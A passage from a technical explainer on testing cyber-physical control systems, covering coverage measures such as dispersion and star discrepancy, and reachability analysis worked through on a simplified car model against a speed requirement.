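A tester without a disturbance model can instead measure *coverage*, or how thoroughly the tests fill the space of possible inputs. Corso and colleagues describe several ways to measure it.

*Dispersion* is the radius of the largest ball that fits in the input space without containing a tested input. In principle, a small dispersion can support a proof that no input fails. For example, if robustness changes by at most 5 per unit of distance and every input is within 0.1 of a test, then no input can fail when every test has a robustness above 0.5. But a black-box tester doesn't know how fast robustness can change, and dispersion shrinks very slowly as tests are added when the input space has many dimensions.

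If each input is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, putting every point within 0.1 of a test takes at least 32 tests for two inputs and at least 3.9 billion for the ten inputs of AT1. With 15,000 tests on AT1, some point will be at least 0.35 from all of them, wherever the tests are placed.

Dispersion is also hard to calculate in many dimensions, so testers can use an average over a grid:

coverage = 1 − the average of min(d, δ)/δ,

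where d is the distance from a grid point to the nearest test and δ is the grid spacing. For four grid points with a spacing of 1 and distances of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 3, the coverage is 57.5%. The grid brings back the original problem, since a spacing of 0.1 already means billions of grid points for AT1's ten numbers.

*Star discrepancy* measures how evenly the tests are spread. It is the largest difference between a region's share of the tests and its share of the volume. If half the tests fall in a tenth of the space, the discrepancy is at least 0.4. A small gap barely affects it. If a corner with one 64-millionth of the volume has no tests, its two shares differ by only one 64-millionth, so a set of tests could have a discrepancy near zero and still miss every violation of AT1.

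Coverage can also refer to the states that the simulation reaches, such as combinations of road speed, engine speed and gear. Some combinations are impossible, so this coverage may never get close to 100%. Testers can instead track its *growth*, the increase per added test, and stop when it becomes very small. Slow growth may mean that the tests have reached nearly every possible state, but it may also mean that the search is stuck. For example, random tests of AT1 would probably stop reaching new top speeds long before any reached 120.

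### What reachability analysis can prove

*Reachability analysis* is a formal verification method that calculates a set containing every state a system can reach under any permitted input. If that set contains no forbidden state, the model has no failures.

Take a simplified car whose speed v changes at the rate a − 0.04v, where the throttle can set a anywhere from 0 to 8. Starting from rest, the highest speed it can reach by time t is

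(8 / 0.04) × (1 − e^(−0.04t)),

which is about 110 at 20 seconds. This car therefore satisfies AT1. The calculation covers full throttle, and it also covers signals that change too quickly for any choice of control points to represent.

Most systems have no such exact solution, so tools calculate a set that is somewhat too large. Suppose a tool can't represent the drag exactly and lets the 0.04 vary between 0.03 and 0.05. The highest speed it can't rule out is (8 / 0.03) × (1 − e^(−0.6)), or about 120.3. The set therefore includes speeds above the limit, although the car never exceeds it. The tester has neither a proof nor a counterexample, and has to repeat the analysis with a tighter approximation.

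Reachability analysis also needs the system's equations, and a tighter approximation usually takes more computation. Gear changes add computation because the tool may have to follow several gears at once. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) describes a competition between five tools on seven benchmark problems with nonlinear equations. Three of the problems combined continuous motion with sudden switches.

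FReaK doesn't need the system's equations because it analyses its surrogate instead. But a proof about the surrogate doesn't necessarily hold for the real system, which may still fail wherever the surrogate is inaccurate.

Engineers can sometimes prove part of a system correct and test the rest. The equations of a small braking controller may be simple enough for a proof that the car stops in time whenever the controller receives a correct distance reading. The neural network that estimates the distance is usually too large for such a proof, so engineers have to test how often its readings are wrong.
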